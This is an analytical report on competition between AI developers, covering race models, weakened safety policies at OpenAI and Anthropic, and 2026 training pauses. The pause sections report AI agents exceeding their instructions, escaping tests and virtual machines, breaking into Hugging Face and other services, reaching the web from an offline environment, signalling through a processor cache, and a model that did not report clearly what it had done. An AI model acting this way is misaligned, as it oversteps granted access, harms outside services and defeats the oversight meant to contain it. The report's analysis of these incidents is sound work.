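Progress in general ability can speed up while particular skills also jump. The most striking candidate for such a jump is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive worlds without instructions, where a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and solved five tasks that every earlier model had failed.

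On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up, which ARC Prize also uses for other companies' models, and 99.9% with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point gap is a gain from elicitation, and only the lower score is comparable with earlier ones. Even so, a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months is extremely fast.

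Whether the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was a jump depends on inputs that the companies keep secret. The step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 comes closest to a jump, because it took place between successive models from one developer. ARC Prize attributes it to better logical reasoning, which lets the model explore and plan more independently. But Anthropic may have used far more compute or trained the model on similar puzzles, either of which would make a large gain less surprising. The ECI rose at its usual pace over roughly the same period, so the gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not reflect a sudden improvement in every ability.

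OpenAI's experience with mathematics is similar. The company had tried its models on open problems for more than a year before the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve important ones. Only a complete proof counts, so the models may have been getting closer for months beforehand. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, so the results were a surprise even if the models had improved gradually.

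In the record up to December 2026, general progress clearly sped up around 2024 and probably sped up again at Anthropic, and some narrow gains may have been jumps. There is no sign of a large jump in general ability, which roughly fits Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity. A narrow jump could still cause a general speed-up if the skill were AI research. Pachocki thinks this could happen as soon as 2027, with a rush of advances in pre-training like the one his colleagues saw in mathematics. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

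## Why competition may crowd out safety caution

However fast progress is, a developer that sees a dangerous ability coming could hold its model back until safeguards are ready. The argument that competition will prevent this has four premises: safety work takes time or reduces performance, releasing first brings an advantage, much of the harm from a failure falls on people other than the developer, and no developer can trust its rivals to wait. Each premise is partly true, to a degree that depends on the product, the kind of harm and the number of competitors.

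### Four premises and their weak points

Safety work takes staff, computers and time that a developer could spend on a more capable model. It can also make a product less attractive. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars. But some safety work improves the product. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that few people would buy a self-driving car that lacked either performance or safety.

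The premise survives this objection in a weaker form. Even if the first million dollars of safety work makes a product better, a developer in a hurry will cut the last million if it would buy more speed elsewhere. Safety may also become more expensive as models improve, which the 2023 paper calls a safety tax. In simplified form:

Safety ∝ (safety spending)^a × (performance)^(−θ)

If a and θ are both 0.5, a developer that doubles its model's performance has to double its safety spending to keep the model as safe as before.

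Being first can bring trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips and researchers, but latecomers can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite work on other industries in which the latecomers' advantages often outweigh the pioneer's, so they present their own analysis as a pessimistic case. AI development may also have no finishing line. Since GPT-4, no model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index for much more than three months, so a developer that comes second soon gets another chance to lead. But short leads also mean that rivals are close, and in the best-known model of AI races, the danger is greatest when rivals are close.

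A developer without rivals may also hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: a preference for earlier profits, a hazard that others share, and the contest itself. Without the contest, the preference for earlier profits would remain.

The third premise also applies to other products. Faulty brakes can injure pedestrians as well as the people who bought the car, and the manufacturer has too little reason to prevent injuries to pedestrians unless courts or regulators make it pay. Even strict liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent a very large disaster. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it.

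Developers have a reason for caution because a catastrophe would ruin the firm that caused it, but a rival's catastrophe would ruin them too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a market with enough firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, every firm loses 200 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40%. A firm that builds AGI expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival builds it at the same risk, the firm expects −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it would rather build it itself.

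The fourth premise, distrust, determines whether this preference turns into a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence of what either company would do, because a company that planned to continue would also want its rivals to think it was willing to pause.

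### The race in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which OpenAI cited in the GPT-4 system card, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

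Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − d, which is also the value it can expect. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore undercut the leader if:

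s − d > s(1 − e), or s > d/e

To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety level no higher than d/e, up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is then 1 − d/e, or zero if the lead, d, is at least as large as e. This matches the paper's formula. The paper explains only briefly that, at this level of safety, the second team would not gain enough from winning to justify the extra risk.

The table shows the results for a lead of 0.3.

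| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster | Second team's expected value, whether it undercuts or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The e in this derivation is the second team's enmity. A leader with no ill will towards anyone still has to cut its precautions if its closest rival badly wants to beat it. The highest level of safety the leader can hope for is d/e. A second team that will lose anyway has nothing to gain or lose by choosing a very low level of safety, and if it does, the leader has to lower its own safety to stay ahead. With e at 0.5, the leader's safety could end up anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

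Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random from the range 0 to μ. A large μ means skill matters more than risk-taking, which always makes the race safer. The next table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
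| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. If nobody knows who is ahead, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning, and it bears the extra risk from cutting its precautions only if it wins. As n grows, each team expects to bear less of that risk, so the equilibrium level of safety, μ/(en), falls.

Surprisingly, more knowledge also usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has no particular rival to fear. There are exceptions, such as a race between two teams with μ at 0.5 and e at 0.5, where the risk falls from 78% if each team knows only its own capability to 67% if they know everything. Extra teams can also make the race safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and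 e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

The probabilities illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, since nobody can measure a real company's e or μ. The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, without a chance to respond to the others, and the result about knowledge depends heavily on this assumption.

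### How a jump changes the race

In this model, a jump in ability matters because it changes the lead. The table starts from a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity.

| Event | New lead | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.3 | 70% |
| The leader gains 0.4 | 0.7 | 30% |
| The second team gains 0.25 | 0.05 | 95% |
| The second team gains 0.6 and overtakes | 0.3 | 70% |
| The second team gains 1 and overtakes | 0.7 | 30% |

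A sudden gain in capability leaves room for caution if it widens the gap between teams, whichever team makes it, but almost none if it brings them level. By this reasoning, the world is safer when one developer suddenly pulls far ahead than when several advance side by side.

That conclusion assumes that losing teams give up, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent do the same, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave like this, one developer's jump could make its rivals more reckless. However, a game with volunteers is only modest evidence about large companies, and in Armstrong's model a reckless team does no direct harm if it still loses.

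The prospect of a jump can also make a race worse before any jump happens. Askell and colleagues argue that a system years ahead of all others would be such a large prize that customers and courts would have little influence on whoever was close to building it. Developers might then treat the race as a single round, with no later chance to reward or punish one another. The model also leaves out any danger from the jump itself, which may give a developer an ability before it has safeguards ready.

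### When better safety methods lead to more risk

Cheaper safety methods may reduce risk less than expected. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why, using Robert Trager and colleagues' 2022 model of the trade-off between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company build the same system at less risk, or a more capable system at the same risk as before. Competition pushes the company towards the more capable system.

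Suppose the probability of disaster, in per cent, is five times a system's performance. Companies competing at a performance of 6 then run a 30% risk. If a safety breakthrough halves the multiplier to 2.5, the risk at that performance falls to 15%. But if competition drives companies back to their old risk, they will raise performance to 12 and lose the whole safety gain.

This can't happen if companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach. If the limit is 8, the risk after the breakthrough is only 20%. A smaller breakthrough that cut the multiplier from 5 to 4 would not reduce the risk, because companies could raise performance to 7.5, which is below the limit, and return to a risk of 30%. Safety research then helps most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as they can.

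Complete cancellation is an extreme case. People who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, but the belts still save lives. Modeling Cooperation argues that competition makes the effect larger for companies than for drivers. Its model also gives reason to doubt that AI help with safety research will solve the problem by itself, since developers can use the time it saves to build a stronger system sooner.

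### When rivals can hold back together

Askell and colleagues treat careless development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Let p be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival taking care. Let a be its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and z if neither is careful. It will take care if:

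p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × z

If a developer gets 10 when it and its rival are both careful (a), 0 when only it is careful (b), 8 when only the rival is careful (c) and 4 when neither is (z), it does better by being careful only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will be too. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help, which are more trust, higher values of a and b, and lower values of c and z. In this example, changing any one payoff by two points in the helpful direction reduces the required confidence to 50%. But if c is 12, the developer is in a prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust is enough because it gains more by cheating a careful rival than by being careful too.

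Whether AI is such a case depends on how dangerous it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, compares pausing with building. If the rival pauses, a developer that builds alone gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D in a disaster with probability q. Building is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W > qD, which means:

q < W / (W + D)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold for q, the probability of disaster, is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, each side wants to pause if the other does and to build if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partner. An agreement can then hold without punishments, provided each side can check what the other is doing. A weakness of the argument is that both sides have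 to believe in the danger. A developer that puts q at 2% will keep building, and a rival that puts it at 20% will build too because it knows this.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for a race without a finish. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, there is a risk λ per year of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Racing means always going at full speed, and pacing means staying level with safety. If λ is constant, then:

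- only racing can last if λ < (1 − g)(α − β)
- either can last if λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α
- only pacing can last if λ > (1 − g)α

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing instead of pacing. The upper limit is what a leader gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, g is 0.5, and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The limits are then 5% and 15%, and the model gives these results:

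| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | What can last | Longest pause that level firms would accept | Longest time a firm can hide its progress before pacing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Racing | None | Pacing fails at once |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 11 months | 1 year |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 3.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 20% | Pacing | 5.2 years | No limit |

A jump can also end cooperation without changing the gap between the firms, as the third column shows. At a yearly risk of 10%, firms that are level with each other will stop and let safety catch up if that takes 3.2 years or less. If a sudden advance means safety would need longer than that, waiting is no longer worthwhile for them and they keep racing.

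The last column concerns secrecy. A firm that builds in private gains a lead before its rival can respond, so pacing is easier to sustain if outsiders report on unreleased models. Armstrong finds that ignorance is safer, but in his model teams act only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each holds back partly because it knows its rival would notice a sprint and start one too.

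The model optimistically assumes that both firms know the risk and agree on it, and that safety advances at the same speed whatever they do. A firm that doubted the danger, or moved its safety staff to product work, would make pacing harder.

A binding promise by one firm can also help. In Armstrong's race with a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the second team expects a payoff of 0.3. If it withdrew for good, the leader could take full precautions and the second team would expect 0.5. But once the leader has relaxed, the second team could return and win with a safety level of almost 0.7, so the leader has to be sure it won't. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI is a loosely worded commitment of this kind. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm's caution slows its rivals if it is credible, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push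 AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

### A race that begins with a belief

In the middle rows of the table, neither the technology nor the market determines whether firms race or pace. Each firm races because it expects the other to, even though both would earn more if both paced. The race may therefore be partly a self-fulfilling expectation. Askell and colleagues warn that even describing companies as pure profit-seekers can encourage them to act that way, but they make this assumption themselves to study a bad case.

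*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can't start again once they stop, where each suspects that the other will never stop. If the firms have little trust that their rival might stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision is tempted to let the rival stop first.

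Expecting a rival to race is only one reason to race. If the risk is low enough, or a developer thinks it is, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and reassurance that the rival will hold back changes nothing. Talk of an inevitable race therefore does the most damage where developers already agree that the danger is serious.

### Customers, courts and reputation

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive. AI developers face weaker versions of the same pressures.

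*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this pressure with two developers that share a market in proportion to their speed. A developer that skips precautions may be found out and lose all its customers. If skipping them makes it twice as fast as a careful rival, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half, unless it is caught. Leaving aside the direct cost of precautions, skipping them raises its expected share only if the chance of exposure is below 25%, because 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2. At four times the speed, the limit rises to 37.5%.

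Customers and courts give developers good reasons to make ordinary products reliable, but weak reasons to guard against rare disasters. Users quickly notice a chatbot that invents legal cases or leaks private data, and business customers can leave. They are much less likely to notice that a model would help one person in a million to make a weapon, or that its developer skipped a test. The people harmed may not be customers, and if the first failure is a catastrophe, the developer loses its reputation only after the harm is done.

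Companies can strengthen these incentives by policing one another. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for the industry, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One likely reason is that a government regulator can punish nuclear operators who ignore the institute.

### Careful developers at the frontier

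Some developers argue that a careful company should stay at the frontier because it can set norms there. Others may copy its safety tests, governments may turn its methods into rules, and it will have some say over how the most capable systems are deployed. If it fell behind, less careful companies would make those decisions. This argument has some support from Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, who find that a publicly funded project that put safety first could lead private firms to be more cautious.

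In Armstrong's model, a careful company can increase the risk by entering the race. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the risk is 70%. If a careful company enters 0.1 behind the leader, the risk rises to 90%. If it enters 0.1 ahead, the risk is also 90%, because a small lead limits its precautions as it would any other company's. It makes the race safer only if it gets more than 0.3 ahead. However, the model assumes that every leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. A leader that thought the danger imaginary might take none, and a careful company that overtook such a leader would reduce the risk even with a small lead.

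*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that faster development leaves less time for safety research. Researchers use each generation of AI systems to study safety, and if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation before the next replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety and into capabilities. A careful company that speeds up the field to keep its place may therefore lose some of the time it hoped to use for safety.

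A company has the strongest case for staying at the frontier if it takes the place of a careless one, or if its safety practices spread because rivals can adopt them with little effort. The case is weakest if it adds one more close competitor and matches every launch. A company can't easily tell in advance which effect it will have, and it has a commercial interest in believing that it will make the field safer.

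## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Theories of development races predict that companies will weaken their safety commitments when careless rivals are close. OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened theirs in writing. But in 2026 both stopped training or withheld models from the public while rivals kept releasing theirs, which the simplest of these theories don't predict.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

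OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that reduce that risk enough. A model has "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development.

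The April 2025 version contains an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it has to meet these conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
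- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected system would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This argument is reasonable if the danger comes from people who would switch to the least protected model. It is less convincing if OpenAI's model is more capable than the rival's, or if a model might act harmfully on its own, because each unprotected model then adds to the risk.

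Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause can't by itself cause a downward spiral between two companies that both follow it, since they can't each be more protective than the other. But it could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards greatly if a rival had almost none. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether that condition is met.

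Even without the exception, rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions. Whenever its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers what other developers have released and how well they safeguarded it.

Evidence that OpenAI cut back its testing is weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports, from shortly before the new framework, that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, whose review took six months. The framework supports only part of this. OpenAI says there that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, and that it needs automated tests to keep up, along with slower expert studies where necessary. Automation could make testing faster without making it worse, but some dangerous abilities may show up only after weeks of expert effort.

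### Anthropic's conditional promise to delay

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is less strict and makes delay depend on competitors.

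| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
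| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires a delay when a close competitor has a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but in Armstrong's race model a close rival leaves a leader little room for caution.

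The promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional cooperation that can work in a stag hunt. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four such competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do is 41%.

Under the policy's working definition, a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, which suggests that the company was near this threshold. However, METR used a later baseline and did not attribute the whole increase to AI.

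Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others trained and deployed models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It changed its rule because of what it expected rivals to do, which fits the idea that expectations can drive a race.

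In its announcement, Anthropic gave further reasons, some of which would apply even to a company without rivals. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Some safeguards might also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's parameters against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

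The old pledge was also less firm than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic had loosened a requirement before, in May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards. It decided that the security part of that standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model. Anthropic justified the change on technical grounds, saying that the threats in question did not depend much on theft by a few employees. The timing looks convenient, but it doesn't show that competition was the motive.

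### Training pauses in 2026

The weaker written commitments did not prevent a series of real delays.

| Developer and date | What came before | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A break-in by its agents, and signs that a new model had Critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
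| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its own models | External hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | About a week |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results in its own tests | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released a successor seven weeks later |
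| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

The August pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. OpenAI had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on tasks that let them execute code, and later wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, and restarted on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

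Besides the break-in, which had already caused harm, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* cites a second reason for the pause, preliminary test evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment, and that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced this behaviour. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

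OpenAI's rules had also fallen behind its models. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting them in August 2026, when it already thought Astra might have reached such a level.

In September, despite security improvements made in August, a model training in a supposedly offline environment found a way onto the web and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had removed many internet connections after the July break-in but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. OpenAI later had AI agents attack the services that used these connections, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

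The agents also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and could exchange messages by manipulating a processor's memory cache. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its models to practise on. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October without internet access. It has not said how good its safeguards must become before it restores the connection.

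Press accounts disagree about how quickly OpenAI reacted. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident to the 2nd, while the Press Trust of India dates it to the 20th. If the earlier date is right, about three weeks passed before the wider pause.

The September incident suggests that serious problems remained after two weeks of work in August. OpenAI may have hurried back to training because of its rivals. Or it may not have known about the remaining weaknesses, in which case a company without rivals could have made the same mistake.

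Anthropic had similar problems, though Amodei describes them as less severe. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that Anthropic had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

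### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' findings, and confirmed this the same day the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The company also wanted the model to report more clearly what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

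This decision involved more foresight than the training pauses did, since OpenAI acted before customers had the model. But it came a week after OpenAI had paused training because agents exceeded their instructions, and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing the model then could have been embarrassing as well as dangerous.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol. Both models reached the Critical level for hacking and the High level for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest.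 OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that a week later OpenAI brought GPT-6.2, with the same High rating for self-improvement, to ordinary chats for paying ChatGPT users.

In the 2025 framework, a model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The framework lists only a security standard specifically for that level, but its general rule for High models also requires sufficient safeguards before release. The Critical level, which would halt development until OpenAI had defined suitable safeguards, is much higher. One sign of it would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Improvement at two or three times the 2024 rate would therefore still be well below that trigger.

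The GPT-6.2 release shows that OpenAI can withhold one version and still compete with the next, but not whether seven weeks were enough. OpenAI had commercial reasons not to wait longer, because Anthropic planned to go public days later and OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of a delay without a preceding incident. The company moved the start of pre-training from November to January to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what the developer intends. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that no security incident had caused the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. But he had written in September that every frontier developer should act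 as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, so incidents elsewhere did influence his thinking.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next AI model by at least six weeks while smaller research projects continued, and that it will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough in January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may matter more than the delay itself, which would bring little benefit if nobody used the time for safety work.

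Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. It did not withdraw Claude Fable 5.2, which was already on sale. OpenAI used that model as a comparison for GPT-6.2, and subscribers could still use it in December.

Delaying a release loses a company sales but doesn't necessarily slow its research. Anthropic can still use unreleased models internally, so it is testing a rule for newly trained models that advance the frontier. Everyone must wait 14 days before using such a model to improve the next generation, though staff may use it for security and safety research during that time.

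Anthropic had weakened its written promise in February, and Amodei's delay went further than the new policy on competitors required. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were close together, so Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, and nothing suggests that it had strong evidence of adequate safety at every rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still contained the appendix on competitors.

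### Whether rivals gained

Google kept releasing models while the other two slowed down. It launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a coding index. thezvi described the response to Neon as remarkably positive and quoted one user who said it had solved problems that no other model, including Fable 5.2, could solve.

The pauses probably did not cause this success. Google must have begun work on Gemini 4 long before them, and a rival's two-week pause is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. OpenAI also soon had a competitive new product, GPT-6.2 Astra, which by OpenAI's own figures beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost.

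Anthropic's delay could do more harm to its competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. But the delay will affect its products only from the date the delayed model would have been ready, so nobody could measure the effect by December 2026.

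### Attempts to change the incentives

In July 2026, employees in the AI industry published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) took up the phrase and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

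Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right about 2023, developers may have seen little use for a pause then, so the fact that they didn't pause is weaker evidence of competitive pressure.

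Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Competition law is normally meant to stop rivals from agreeing to slow down, and Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would raise legal problems and need government support.

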